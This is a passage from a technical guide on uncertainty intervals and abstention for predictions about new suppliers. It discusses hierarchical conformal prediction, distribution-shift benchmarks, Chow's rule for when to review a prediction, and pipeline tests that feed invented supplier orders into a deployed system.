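3. Give each calibration supplier a weight of 1/(*K* + 1), and share it equally among that supplier's lines.
4. Put the last 1/(*K* + 1) at infinity, to represent the new supplier, whose misses are unknown.
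5. Sort the misses and add up their weights, starting from the smallest miss, until the total reaches 95%. The miss at that point is the distance from the prediction to either end of the interval.

The next table works through a small invented case with four calibration suppliers, W, X, Y and Z. Each has a weight of 1/5.

| Miss, in days | Supplier | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | 5% | 5% |
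| 2 | W | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | W | 5% | 15% |
| 4 | W | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | X | 10% | 30% |
| 6 | Z | 10% | 40% |
| 7 | Y | 20% | 60% |
| 9 | X | 10% | 70% |
| 12 | Z | 10% | 80% |
| Infinity | New supplier | 20% | 100% |

A 70% interval is the prediction ±9 days. Ordinary split conformal prediction would weight the nine lines equally and use the seventh smallest miss, which is only 7 days because W's four easy lines make up almost half of the data. HCP gives W's four lines together the same weight as Y's single line. Weighting by supplier is right because the new supplier is one more draw from the population of suppliers.

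If the five suppliers are exchangeable, and so are the lines within each supplier, the interval covers the new supplier's outcome with probability at least 70%. As with split conformal prediction, this holds for any model and any error distribution. Better attributes still help by reducing the prediction errors. In the previous section's example, knowing whether a supplier is domestic or overseas would narrow the 95% interval from ±11.4 to ±10.7 days.

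### How many suppliers the calibration needs

In the table, the finite misses add up to only 80%, so a 90% interval would be infinitely wide. To get a finite interval, the weight at infinity must be no larger than the permitted share of failures, α:

1/(*K* + 1) ≤ α, so *K* ≥ 1/α − 1

A 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration suppliers, a 95% interval at least 19 and a 99% interval at least 99. Nine suppliers with 10,000 lines each would still be too few for a 95% interval.

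These minimums give very cautious intervals. With 19 suppliers, the running total reaches 95% only at the largest finite miss, so the one delivery with that miss sets the width. If the manufacturer used 200 of its 400 suppliers for calibration, the interval would only have to contain about 95.5% of the weighted calibration misses. Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit that would then put coverage at 96% at most, assuming that misses from different suppliers are never exactly equal.

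A company with 25 suppliers that used 19 for calibration would have only six left for training. Lee and colleagues also describe versions of HCP that use every supplier for both purposes, but these need more computation.

HCP builds on *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018). One method in that paper draws one record at random from each group and applies ordinary conformal prediction to the drawn records, which are exchangeable. This wastes most of the data, and the interval depends heavily on which records are drawn. When Dunn and colleagues repeated the draw on one simulated data set of 100 groups, the lower end of the 90% interval ranged from −3.7 to −1.2.

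Another of their methods, *pooling*, gives each calibration group equal weight but puts no weight at infinity, so its intervals are always finite. Dunn and colleagues could prove correct coverage only as the number of groups grows without limit. Lee and colleagues later showed that pooling is the same as HCP with a slightly lower coverage target. With 19 calibration suppliers, a nominal 95% interval from pooling is guaranteed only about 90% coverage.

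In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with a coverage target of 80% and ten calibration groups, HCP covered 85.5% of outcomes and pooling covered 76.6%. With 50 groups, HCP covered 81.3% and pooling covered 79.5%. The choice between the two methods therefore matters mainly when a company has few calibration groups.

### A supplier with a few deliveries

HCP doesn't use a new supplier's own deliveries. After ten deliveries that were all about 12 days late, it would give the same interval for the eleventh as for the first. The manufacturer can't simply add the ten lines to the calibration data, because the suppliers would then no longer be exchangeable. The new supplier's number of lines depends on when someone asked for a prediction, while the number for each older supplier was determined differently.

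Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, published a solution in August 2026. Suppose the manufacturer has 20 older suppliers with 21 lines each, and a new supplier with ten. The version of the method that Mallick and colleagues tested would go through these steps:

1. Find the older suppliers with more than ten lines, and keep those with the fewest, up to half of all older suppliers. Here that means ten suppliers, with ties broken at random. The other ten train a *global* model.
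2. Choose one of the ten kept suppliers at random as a "donor". The new supplier borrows the donor's number of lines, 21, and the donor takes no further part. Nine calibration suppliers remain.
3. For each of these nine and for the new supplier, average the outcomes of the first five lines, which is half of the ten available. Blend this *local* average with the global model's prediction. The local average gets a weight of 5 ÷ (10 + 5), or one-third, where the 10 is the number of training suppliers.
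4. Calculate the misses on each supplier's other 16 lines. The new supplier has only five of these so far, so count its other 11 misses as infinite.
5. Give each of the ten suppliers a weight of one-tenth, share it among the 16 lines, and find the interval as in HCP.

The weight at infinity is now 11/160, or 6.9%, so a 90% interval is finite but a 95% interval isn't. As the new supplier's deliveries accumulate, fewer of its misses are unknown, and the weight at infinity falls to 0.9% with 20 deliveries on file.

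Borrowing a size makes the new supplier comparable with the others without having to model how many orders it will eventually receive. Under the method's assumptions, coverage is at least the stated level, however few deliveries the new supplier has. Because the donor is chosen at random, two analysts with the same data can get different intervals. Mallick and colleagues offer a version that averages over donors, but it omits the local fit and its intervals can be wider.

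They tested the method in a simulation with 20 older groups of 21 records each, and on incomes from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. In the second test, each group was an area of California with at least 100,000 residents, and the outcome was the annual income of a foreign-born full-time worker who had arrived since 2000. Each of the 1,000 trials used 20 areas as older groups and one as the new group. The table shows the results for 90% intervals, where width is the distance between an interval's two ends.

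| Method | Records from the new group | Simulation: width | Simulation: coverage | Income: width | Income: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised HCP | 0 | 34.2 | 92.4% | $523,000 | 98.3% |
| Generalised HCP | 5 | 27.5 | 92.5% | $316,000 | 97.0% |
| Generalised HCP | 10 | 21.2 | 91.8% | $248,000 | 96.3% |
| Generalised HCP | 15 | 17.5 | 91.0% | $201,000 | 95.0% |
| Generalised HCP | 20 | 13.6 | 89.3% | $175,000 | 93.8% |
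| HCP | Uses none | 33.5 | 92.6% | $531,000 | 98.3% |
| Pooling | Uses none | 27.3 | 87.2% | $153,000 | 88.2% |

In the simulation, most of the gain came from the local average. Without it, the width after 20 records was 26.7 instead of 13.6.

The income results are less impressive than the 67% reduction in width suggests. HCP had only ten areas for calibration, so a 90% interval had to contain 99% of the weighted misses, and a few very high incomes put that 99% point extremely far out. Pooling, which puts no weight at infinity, gave a narrower interval than the new method did with 20 local records, although its coverage was slightly below the target. Much of the improvement over HCP therefore came from removing the penalty for having few groups, a penalty that would be very small for a company with 200 calibration suppliers.

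The rule for blending the local and global predictions could also be improved. In a simulation like the first but with groups of varying size, five records from the new group gave intervals 27.2 wide under the standard rule and 9.0 wide when the local average had a weight of 6/7. The standard rule's intervals were wider because it gave the local average too little weight. The variance of the unseen group effects was 25 and the variance within a group was about 2, so after two records the partial pooling formula would give the local average a weight of 25 ÷ (25 + 2/2), or 0.96, whereas the standard rule gave it 0.17.

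In another simulation, where groups differed little and the global model was as good as possible, raising the local weight from 1/7 to 6/7 widened the interval from 4.4 to 5.7. The guarantee also holds for other weights if the same rule applies to every supplier, so the manufacturer could estimate suitable weights from its training suppliers.

### When new suppliers differ from old ones

Exchangeability between suppliers means that nobody could pick out the new supplier from the delivery records alone. But a company may choose a new supplier because it is cheap, because the usual source has run out of capacity, or because the company is entering a new country. If these suppliers deliver later or less predictably than the calibration suppliers did, coverage falls below the stated level by an amount the method can't calculate.

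The lines within a supplier must also be exchangeable, so a supplier's first order must be like its later ones. If new suppliers run 3 days later than established ones, as in the previous section's example, and τ = 3, an interval of 4 ± 11.4 days would cover about 92% of their orders instead of 95%. For first orders, the manufacturer can fix this by calibrating only on each supplier's first order, choosing the suppliers in the same way as for a fallback based on early orders.

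HCP allows large suppliers to be more punctual than small ones, as long as new suppliers come from the same mix of large and small. Its generalisation needs a stronger condition, that a supplier's size (its number of lines) be independent of its lateness, because the method gives the new supplier the size of another supplier chosen at random.

This condition is doubtful in purchasing. A manufacturer that stops ordering from late suppliers will have more lines from punctual ones. For a supplier with three deliveries, the generalised method calibrates only on suppliers with at least four, so it leaves out any that the manufacturer dropped after one bad order.

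Mallick and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating groups whose size correlated with their average outcome. Even with a correlation of 0.75 or −0.75, coverage stayed between 89% and 96%, against a target of 90%. This is reassuring about moderate violations, but the new group in the simulation still came from the same population as the others. The test doesn't cover a company whose new suppliers are nearly all small, or one whose small suppliers deliver less predictably as well as later on average.

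The manufacturer can use real newcomers to check all these assumptions at once. It sets a cutoff date, builds the intervals from earlier data, and counts how many of the suppliers that joined later had a first order inside the interval. With 40 newcomers, a correct 95% interval would miss two on average, and the standard error of the measured coverage would be 3.4 percentage points. The check would easily detect coverage of 62%, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 91% from 95%.

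### An average over new suppliers

The guarantee applies to a new supplier drawn at random, so some suppliers can have much lower coverage than others. In the earlier case with τ = 10, an interval of ±21.9 days gives 95% coverage on average. For a supplier whose own average equals the group mean, the interval covers almost every order, since its orders vary by only 5 days. For a supplier that runs 20 days later than the mean, it covers only about 65% of orders.

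The difference is smaller when suppliers are more alike. With τ = 3 and an interval of ±11.4 days, coverage is 98% for an average supplier and 86% for one that runs 6 days later than the mean.

The probability is also an average over the random choice of training and calibration suppliers. With only 19 calibration suppliers, an unusually punctual set could make the intervals too narrow for most new suppliers until someone recalibrates them.

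No method can remove this variation before the supplier's first delivery, unless an attribute shows which kind of supplier it is. Lee and colleagues do offer a stricter variant, HCP², for data where all records in a group have identical inputs. In their simulations, it kept the miss rate low across different inputs but produced much wider intervals when the underlying model was poor.

### New conditions as well as new entities

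A new supplier may also bring conditions that no earlier supplier faced, such as a shipping route the manufacturer has never used. The October 2026 benchmark by Lawal and colleagues tested 95% intervals under such changes on seven public engineering data sets: concrete strength, building heating needs, power-plant output, the drag of water on yachts, wear in a ship's gas turbine, the remaining life of turbofan engines, and carbon monoxide readings from a street sensor.

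Each data set had three levels of difficulty:

- *In distribution:* training and test cases came from the same conditions, usually through a random split.
- *Soft shift:* the test cases were mostly of a kind that was rare in training, such as older concrete.
- *Hard shift:* training contained few or no cases like the test cases. In five data sets, one input went beyond its training range, such as yachts moving faster than any in training. The engines instead had a new type of fault, and the street sensor went from autumn into winter.

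The table gives average interval coverage for all 12 methods, sorted from lowest to highest coverage under hard shift. Width is the average interval width under hard shift, as a share of the outcome's full range.

| Method | How it sets the interval | In distribution | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost | Boosted trees predict a mean and a spread | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 |
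| Quantile network | A neural network predicts the interval's ends | 90% | 85% | 46% | 0.27 |
| LightGBM quantile | Boosted trees predict the interval's ends | 81% | 81% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Split conformal | Boosted trees, plus a fixed margin from past misses | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Bayesian neural network | Many networks with weights drawn at random from a learned distribution | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
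| Quantile forest | Outcomes of training cases in the same branches | 93% | 92% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Conformal quantile regression | LightGBM quantile, with a margin from past misses | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | Predicted noise and disagreement among five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network, run many times with random parts switched off | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
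| Gaussian process | Uncertainty grows with distance from the training data | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | The same, rescaled by past misses | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal quantile regression | Past misses count for more if they come from similar cases | 96% | 95% | 88% (answered cases only) | 0.36 |

The last row isn't comparable with the others under hard shift because the weighted method gave no finite interval in 85% of cases. None of the 11 methods that always gave a finite interval came near 95% coverage under hard shift. The two with the highest coverage also had the widest intervals, at more than half the outcome's range.

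Even under soft shift, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the method's average for most methods. On three data sets, the subgroups were bands of the input that shifted, so the subgroup with the worst coverage was the one furthest from the training data.

Coverage under hard shift depended more on the type of change than on the method. Where an input went beyond its training range, the 11 methods averaged 46% coverage, compared with 81% for the new engine fault and the sensor's first winter. Tree-based methods did especially badly on the building data. Their training buildings had at most 25% glazing, and a tree gives any larger value the same prediction as the largest value in its training data. At 40% glazing, two of these methods still predicted a heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, while the true average was 25.4. The tree-based intervals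 there covered only 2% to 4% of outcomes. Similarly, a tree model of purchase orders would treat a four-tonne casting like the heaviest part in its training data.

Tuning didn't help under hard shift either. Lawal and colleagues chose each method's settings using the training conditions, as a company would have to. Improvements on those conditions tended to carry over to the in-distribution and soft-shift tests, but had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under hard shift.

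Seven data sets are too few to rank the methods, and three of them come from simulators. The benchmark also tested unfamiliar conditions more than unfamiliar entities, so the loss needn't be as large for a new supplier of ordinary brackets from a familiar country. When the conditions are new as well, calibrating on whole suppliers can't restore the guarantee, because none of those suppliers' misses occurred under the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues see three options for such cases: using physical knowledge of how the outcome must behave, measuring a few outcomes under the new conditions, or making no prediction.

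## Abstaining and passing the case to a person

A model can also return no prediction and pass the order to a buyer. This is called *abstention*, and the share of cases the model answers is its *answer rate*. Every abstention takes a buyer's time, so the company has to decide when a review is worth the money and how the software should recognise those cases.

### Ambiguous orders and unfamiliar ones

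*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for abstaining. The first, *ambiguity rejection*, applies when a case is of a familiar kind but the model still can't determine its outcome. Suppose half of a known supplier's 200 deliveries were on time and half were 20 days late, and nothing in the order data distinguishes them. Another 200 deliveries would not help the model tell them apart, though a new input field might. The model can also be too simple for the pattern, like a straight line fitted to a curve, and more data would not fix that either.

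In *novelty rejection*, a model abstains on cases very unlike anything in its training data. Such a case can be a new supplier's first order or a known bracket supplier's first four-tonne casting. More records help because the model lacks records of such cases.

The buyer needs to know why the model abstained. With the erratic supplier, it makes sense to hold more stock or find out what the late orders have in common. With a new supplier, the buyer can phone and ask about capacity.

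### Chow's rule

In 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow studied when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to answer. In general form, his rule is to abstain when the expected loss from using the prediction exceeds the cost of a review. The company pays one or the other for every case, so always choosing the smaller gives it the lowest expected total.

Suppose a manufacturer larger than the one in the earlier examples predicts 1,000 lines a day, 4% of them for new parts. Relying on the prediction costs an average of 8 per line for known parts and 35 for new ones, in idle machines and rush freight. A review costs 20, which covers the buyer's time and the losses from the buyer's mistakes. Under the rule, the manufacturer relies on predictions for known parts and has a buyer review new ones, which means 40 reviews a day.

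| Policy | Reviews a day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predict every line | 0 | 960 × 8 + 40 × 35 = 9,080 |
| Review new parts only | 40 | 960 × 8 + 40 × 20 = 8,480 |
| Review every line | 1,000 | 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 |

The rule works better with finer groups. In an earlier example, 70% of new parts were revisions of old ones and 30% were new designs. If the expected loss is 17 for a revision and 77 for a new design, the average is still 35, but only the new designs are worth reviewing. That leaves 12 reviews a day, and the daily cost of new parts falls from 800 to 28 × 17 + 12 × 20 = 716.

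When the model predicts a category, the expected loss is the chance of error times the cost of an error. If a wrong answer costs 100, the manufacturer should abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds 20%. An overconfident model may therefore answer when it should abstain. In the fallback section's example, a program reported an 88% chance of a late delivery instead of the correct 78%. It would answer because its reported chance of error is 12%, even though the true chance is 22%, which is above the threshold.

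The expected losses also have to come from suitable tests: an entity holdout for new parts and a time split for known ones.

### A lookup or an uncertainty threshold

A company can trigger abstention in two simple ways. Before the model runs, a *lookup* checks whether the order's codes occurred in the training data. An *uncertainty threshold* uses a score calculated from the model's output, such as its highest class probability, and abstains when the score indicates too much uncertainty.

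Hendrickx and colleagues call a filter like the lookup a "separated" rejector. It works with any model, can be added to an existing one, and makes the reason for each refusal obvious. But because it doesn't take the model's mistakes into account, it is normally useful only for detecting novelty. A "dependent" rejector, such as the threshold, can also detect ambiguity, but its performance is limited by the quality of the score it uses.

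| Order | Lookup | Uncertainty threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First order from a new supplier | Abstains | Depends on what the encoder substitutes for the code |
| Known supplier with erratic deliveries | Predicts | Should abstain |
| Bracket supplier's first four-tonne casting | Predicts if the part code is known | May predict with high confidence |
| Old part under a new number | Abstains | Depends on what the encoder substitutes for the code |

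A confidence threshold can't catch a new supplier if the encoder gives it the same input row as a known supplier. One-hot encoding with a dropped column can give new supplier D the same row as supplier A, and the model is then exactly as confident about D as about A.

The casting shows a different problem. Suppose a model has learned that the log-odds of a late delivery are −2 plus 1 for every 100 kilograms. At 100 kilograms the chance is 27%, and at 200 kilograms it is 50%, where the model is least certain. At four tonnes, far heavier than any part in the training data, the log-odds are 38, so the model is practically certain that the delivery will be late and the order would pass any confidence threshold.

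Scores of this kind mostly measure ambiguity. *High Performance, Low Reliability* (2026) compared four pretrained tabular models against older methods on 112 data sets. The pretrained models were more accurate but also more uncertain, particularly where the data were noisy or the classes were hard to separate. A threshold on the score would make a model abstain in such cases, but that is not evidence that it would abstain on new entities.

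### Patients withheld from hospital data

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested uncertainty scores on groups of patients absent from the models' training data. The models used data from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States.

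Ulmer and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training data, such as newborns, women, emergency admissions or patients with epilepsy. They then tested whether the models were less certain about the withheld group than about ordinary test patients. They measured this with the AUROC, here the probability that a random withheld patient has a higher uncertainty score than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. They tried logistic regression, single neural networks, three kinds of ensemble (several networks whose predictions are averaged) and two methods that vary a network's weights at random. They also tried two methods that learn what a typical patient record looks like without using the outcome.

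In the Boston data, newborns were the only group that the methods could reliably identify. They also differed most from the other patients, with significant differences in 70% of the input fields. Identifying them was useful because the models' mortality predictions for newborns were no better than chance.

Emergency admissions in the Boston data triggered no such warning. Most models predicted mortality for these patients with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75, compared with about 0.84 for ordinary test patients, but the models' uncertainty scores hardly distinguished the two groups. Emergency patients made up 87% of the data, so withholding them left few patients to train on. That may explain some of the loss in accuracy, but the missing warning is a problem whatever the cause. For most other withheld groups, mortality predictions stayed almost as good as usual, so failing to flag those patients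 did little harm.

Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied one randomly chosen input by between 10 and 10,000, as a faulty sensor or a typing error might. Most models became more confident, as in the casting example. The two methods that learned what typical records look like detected the corrupted values but, like the others, missed most of the patient groups, probably because the withheld patients looked much like the rest. New suppliers of ordinary brackets are hard to detect for the same reason, since only their codes distinguish them from known suppliers.

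An earlier study by two of the same researchers was a little more favourable. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, used the same Boston data and also found AUROCs close to 0.5 for most withheld groups. But of all the groups, ensembles detected emergency admissions best, and predictions for that group were relatively poor. Elective admissions got lower uncertainty scores than ordinary patients, and predictions for them were good. Meijerink and colleagues argue that a model needn't flag an unfamiliar group if it predicts well for that group.

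The two studies disagree about emergency admissions, the group for which a warning mattered most, possibly because Meijerink and colleagues gave deaths extra weight in training, which changes the cases a model is unsure about. If such a modelling choice can determine whether a group is detected, a company can't rely on the score without testing it on its own held-out entities.

### Abstention under growing shift

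Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how well abstention separates right answers from wrong ones. They compared models with a perfect ordering, in which a model abstains on all its wrong answers before any right one. If a model is right on 80% of cases, perfect ordering gives 100% accuracy when it answers up to 80% of cases, and 89% (80 ÷ 90) when it answers 90%. The gap between this ideal and the model's actual accuracy shows how much a better uncertainty score could improve accuracy.

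Rabanser and Papernot then distorted simulated points, corrupted photographs with increasing severity, and tested a cancer-detection model on tissue images from a hospital system that had not supplied its training data. As the test data moved further from the training data, accuracy at each answer rate fell further below the ideal. They conclude that abstention no longer isolated the easy cases, so the models gave confident wrong answers. The new-hospital test is the closest of the three to a test on an unseen entity, because a hospital, like a supplier, has its own equipment and procedures.

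Recalibrating the confidence scores does little to improve a model's choice of which cases to refuse. Suppose three orders have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and recalibration lowers them to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The new scores may be more accurate, but their ranking is unchanged, so a model that answers two of the three still refuses the same one. In tests on familiar photographs, temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, made the probabilities more accurate but hardly brought the model closer to the ideal. Ensembles helped most, because averaging several networks can change the ranking. This improvement doesn't show that ensembles recognise new entities, and in the hospital studies ensembles mostly failed to do so.

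### Newer tests on tables

A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. It uses a company's labelled records as context and predicts new rows without further training. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can tell a new entity from an unknown class. On an online marketplace, for example, the model should accept a new seller's listing in a familiar product category but reject a listing in a category absent from the labelled records.

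Wu and colleagues compiled 14 tables in which all test rows come from new entities. With the context fixed, rows from new entities tended to score as more unusual than rows from familiar ones on 13 of 14 existing detection scores. On a table of gesture recordings, one model's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar entities and 0.51 for new ones. These results show a much clearer response to new entities than the hospital studies found, though the differences on the 13 detection scores could still be small.

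However, the scores can't be used to tell what is new. On the gesture table, the model's median confidence was 0.76 for classes it had never seen, higher than for familiar classes from new entities. A row split hides this weakness because its test rows include familiar entities. When new entities replaced them on six of the tables, eight detectors lost between 5.2 and 15.8 percentage points of AUROC at spotting unknown classes. On a confidence score, three pretrained models lost 8.5 to 9.2 points, while CatBoost, a boosting program, lost 5.1 and TabM, a neural network trained on the task, lost 2.1.

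Wu and colleagues count it as a false alarm when a detector flags a new entity of a known class. A manufacturer that wants to review every new supplier would count the same flag as a success, but it can already find every new supplier with a simple lookup. A score is more useful for choosing *which* new suppliers to review, and the team's method can be adapted for this. The method removes some of the known entities from the context, scores them as if they were new, and uses their scores as the standard of comparison. The manufacturer could score held-out suppliers in the same way, then review only new suppliers that score higher than, say, 90% of the held-out ones.

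The method beat the 16 other detectors on average over the 14 tables. Its lead was 7.4 points over a detector tuned to react as little as possible to new entities. Wu and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable.

Another approach judges a whole batch of cases together. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) briefly retrain the last part of a tabular foundation model to contradict its original predictions on an unlabelled batch, while still predicting correctly on familiar cases with known outcomes. These aims conflict when the batch is also familiar. If the model can easily meet both, its original predictions on the batch were not well grounded, and the program raises an alarm.

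On 14 data sets, the alarm did at least as well as 15 alternatives at detecting shifts that made predictions worse, and it had the best balance of results on harmless shifts. With a 5% target and 99 calibration rounds, its false-alarm rate is proven to be at most 6% if the settings are fixed in advance. The mathematical argument that the alarm will detect harmful shifts is weaker. It covers only extreme shifts, and Nguyen and colleagues found that its condition did not hold on any of the ten data sets they checked. The manufacturer could run the alarm on a month's 80 lines with new parts, but could not use it to decide on a single order.

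### Scoring abstention on unseen entities

The usual way to evaluate abstention is to plot the error on answered cases against the answer rate. This plot can be misleading about new entities. Model A in the earlier examples misses by 3 days on known parts and 6 on new ones, or 3.12 days on average. If a lookup abstains on the 40 new parts among 1,000 lines, the average error on the remaining 960 is 3 days. Now suppose an uncertainty threshold instead abstains on 40 lines from erratic known suppliers, on which the model misses by 15 days. The total error falls from 3,120 days to 2,520, an average of 2.63 days over the 960 answered lines. The threshold looks better than the lookup at the same answer rate, even though it abstains on none of the new parts.

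The manufacturer therefore needs two more figures from its entity holdout: the share of lines with unseen entities that the trigger catches, and the share of lines with known entities that it refuses. The lookup catches 100% and refuses 0%, while the threshold in the example catches 0% and refuses 4.2%. The manufacturer should also plot a separate error curve for the unseen entities that the model still answers.

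Even a low refusal rate on known parts can account for most of the reviews. If a trigger catches 80% of new parts and refuses 10% of known ones, it sends the buyers 32 new parts and 96 known parts each day, so three-quarters of their reviews are of known parts. Whether those 96 refusals are needless depends on the losses they avoid. The model can keep making predictions in the background for refused orders. Once the deliveries arrive, the manufacturer can calculate what it would have lost by relying on them. If the average loss is below 20, the reviews weren't worth it. The erratic suppliers in the example were probably worth reviewing, so a company may well want both triggers.

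The threshold may not give the intended answer rate on new data, so it needs to be checked there. In the image study described next, thresholds set for an answer rate of 80% gave rates between 77% and 82% on one data set.

### Uneven abstention between groups

A model that uses a single threshold to decide when to abstain can abstain much more often on some groups than on others. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested this on three models that classify images by comparing them with written descriptions. One data set, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird.

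One study compared two confidence scores. The *margin* is the difference between the model's scores for its two most likely classes, and the *maximum* is the score of the most likely class. With thresholds set for an answer rate of 80%, using the margin gave the least-answered group an answer rate 13.3 to 22.0 percentage points below the overall rate. In the worst case, the model answered 82% of all images but only 60% of that group. Using the maximum reduced the gap to between 4.0 and 6.2 points but raised the error on answered images by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

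The advantage didn't hold on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings. The maximum narrowed the gap for two of the three models, by 2.6 and 4.3 points, and left it almost unchanged for the third. It also raised the error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points for all three. Sahoo and colleagues note that adding random noise to a score also evens out refusals but causes more errors, so they used a noisy margin as a baseline. The maximum was worse than this baseline for the third model on NICO++. No score was best on both data sets, so a company would have to compare the scores on its own groups.

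The groups in this study are image backgrounds, so its gaps don't indicate how large a gap between suppliers is likely to be, but the same calculation applies to suppliers. A lookup answers all orders for known parts and none for new ones, so at an overall answer rate of 96%, the gap for new parts is 96 points. This is intended, though new entities bear the whole burden of review. A threshold could place the same burden on small suppliers or those from one country, and it would be harder to notice.

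Uneven refusals can also be deliberate. Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while its accuracy stays high. Publishing answer rates by group would at least make such a pattern easier to notice.

### Letting a new supplier out of review

If the manufacturer reviews every order from a new supplier, buyers may avoid new suppliers. Suppose a new supplier charges 11 less per order than the present one, but each of its orders costs 20 to review. The net cost is 9, compared with an expected loss of 8 on an order from the present supplier. A buyer who compares one order at a time will stay with the present supplier, so the new one never builds the delivery record that would end the reviews.

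The manufacturer can avoid this by deciding in advance when reviews stop. Suppose a test like the one in the fallback section gives an expected loss per order of 35 for a supplier with no deliveries, 26 after one, 19 after three and 12 after ten. Under Chow's rule, reviews stop after the third delivery, when the expected loss falls below 20. After ten deliveries, an order from the new supplier costs 12 − 11 = 1, which is 7 less than an order from the present one. The three reviewed orders cost only 3 more in total than they would have from the present supplier, so later savings soon cover the extra cost. Chow's rule leaves out this benefit because it treats each order separately and gives no value to the record that an order creates.

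The model also has to use the new deliveries. Until someone retrains it or updates the supplier's average, a supplier with three deliveries is still unseen by the model, and ending the reviews would bring back the loss of 35.

This rule is harder to apply to parts. In the smaller manufacturer's data, the average part has about eight lines in 25 months, so three deliveries take about nine months. A third of the parts occur only once and might never leave review. For these parts, the manufacturer could apply the rule to part families instead. For example, it could stop reviewing revised brackets once predictions for earlier revisions have proved good enough.

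When the model abstains, the screen can still show the buyer a fallback prediction and its interval, with a clear label such as "no deliveries from this supplier; estimate based on 60 similar suppliers". The buyer can use this estimate to place a small or non-urgent order without a full review, and the supplier starts to build a record.

### Checking whether reviewers do better

The cost of 20 per review assumes that buyers judge better than the model does. Suppose 12 of it is the buyer's time and 8 is the expected loss that remains after the review. If the buyer knows no more about a new part than the model, the remaining loss is 35 and the review costs 47 in total, so using the prediction is cheaper. A review is worthwhile only if it brings the remaining loss below 35 − 12 = 23.

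Buyers can phone a new supplier or notice that a drawing is incomplete, but they can't predict a delay that depends on chance, so they are likely to do better in some cases than in others. In the hospital data, Meijerink and colleagues found that declining to make predictions for the most unusual patients slightly lowered accuracy on the rest, probably because some extremely sick patients are both unusual and easy to predict. They note that clinicians could handle such obvious cases without a model.

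The manufacturer can measure whether buyers improve on the fallback prediction. For each refused order, the buyer records an expected delay before seeing the fallback prediction, and the software stores both. When the delivery arrives, the manufacturer compares their errors. If the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of 6 days, 400 orders for different parts give a standard error of 0.3 days for the mean difference. Reviewing 400 orders takes ten working days at 40 a day, or five months at 80 a month. Results for revisions and new designs should be kept separate, because buyers may improve on the fallback for only one of them.

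Comparing predictions can understate the value of a review, because a buyer who expects a delay may prevent it by chasing the supplier. It can also overstate the value, because the buyer may work to make an optimistic estimate come true. The manufacturer can measure the full effect by letting a random tenth of the refused orders go ahead on the labelled fallback alone and comparing their total losses with those of the reviewed orders. If the loss on the fallback is 35 and a review costs 20, skipping four reviews a day adds 60 to the daily loss. The manufacturer can end the test as soon as the result is clear.

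## Injecting unseen entities into a deployed system and monitoring them

In an entity holdout, an analyst prepares a table and gives it directly to the model. In daily use, an order passes through several other programs first. One exports it from the purchasing system, another adds the supplier's country and delivery history, and a third encodes the supplier code. Any of these can alter the code or fill in a blank, and a later program may drop the label that marks a prediction as a fallback. The manufacturer can test the whole chain by *injection*. It invents orders, works out the correct response to each, sends the orders in, and compares the correct responses with what appears on the buyer's screen.

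Injection tests how the system handles a new supplier. It can't measure accuracy, because an invented supplier has no real deliveries to compare with the predictions. In interviews for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), engineers say they generate artificial data for their tests but acknowledge that it is difficult to "truly test ML components" this way. Mishra injected unseen vendor categories into a stress test of purchasing models, but the results discussed for that test concern missing values.

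### Five pass-or-fail checks

In the running example, the system predicts that a new overseas supplier will be 6 days late, with a 95% interval of ±10.7 days. Supplier 20417, also overseas, has 900 lines in the training data that average 12 days late, so the system predicts 12 days for its next order.

| Check | Injected order | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code | An order from supplier 99731, registered as overseas | The prediction is within 0.1 days of 6, the interval extends at least 10.7 days each way, and the label is "new supplier" |
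| Equal attributes | The same order under 50 invented codes | The highest and lowest predictions differ by at most 0.01 days |
| New code for a known supplier | The same order under 20417 and under its new code, V-88012 | Both predictions are within 0.1 days of 12 |
| Reused code | An order under 20417 with another company's tax number | The prediction is within 0.1 days of 6, and the label is "code reused" |
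| Damaged code | An order from 20417 with a space after the code, and one from supplier 00352 without the zeros | Each prediction is within 0.01 days of the one for the correct code, and the label is "known supplier" |

The expected values come from running the right model directly on the same order, so a tolerance of 0.1 days only has to cover rounding. The invented supplier needs an entry in the supplier register. Otherwise the country lookup returns nothing, and the check tests how the system handles missing attributes instead.

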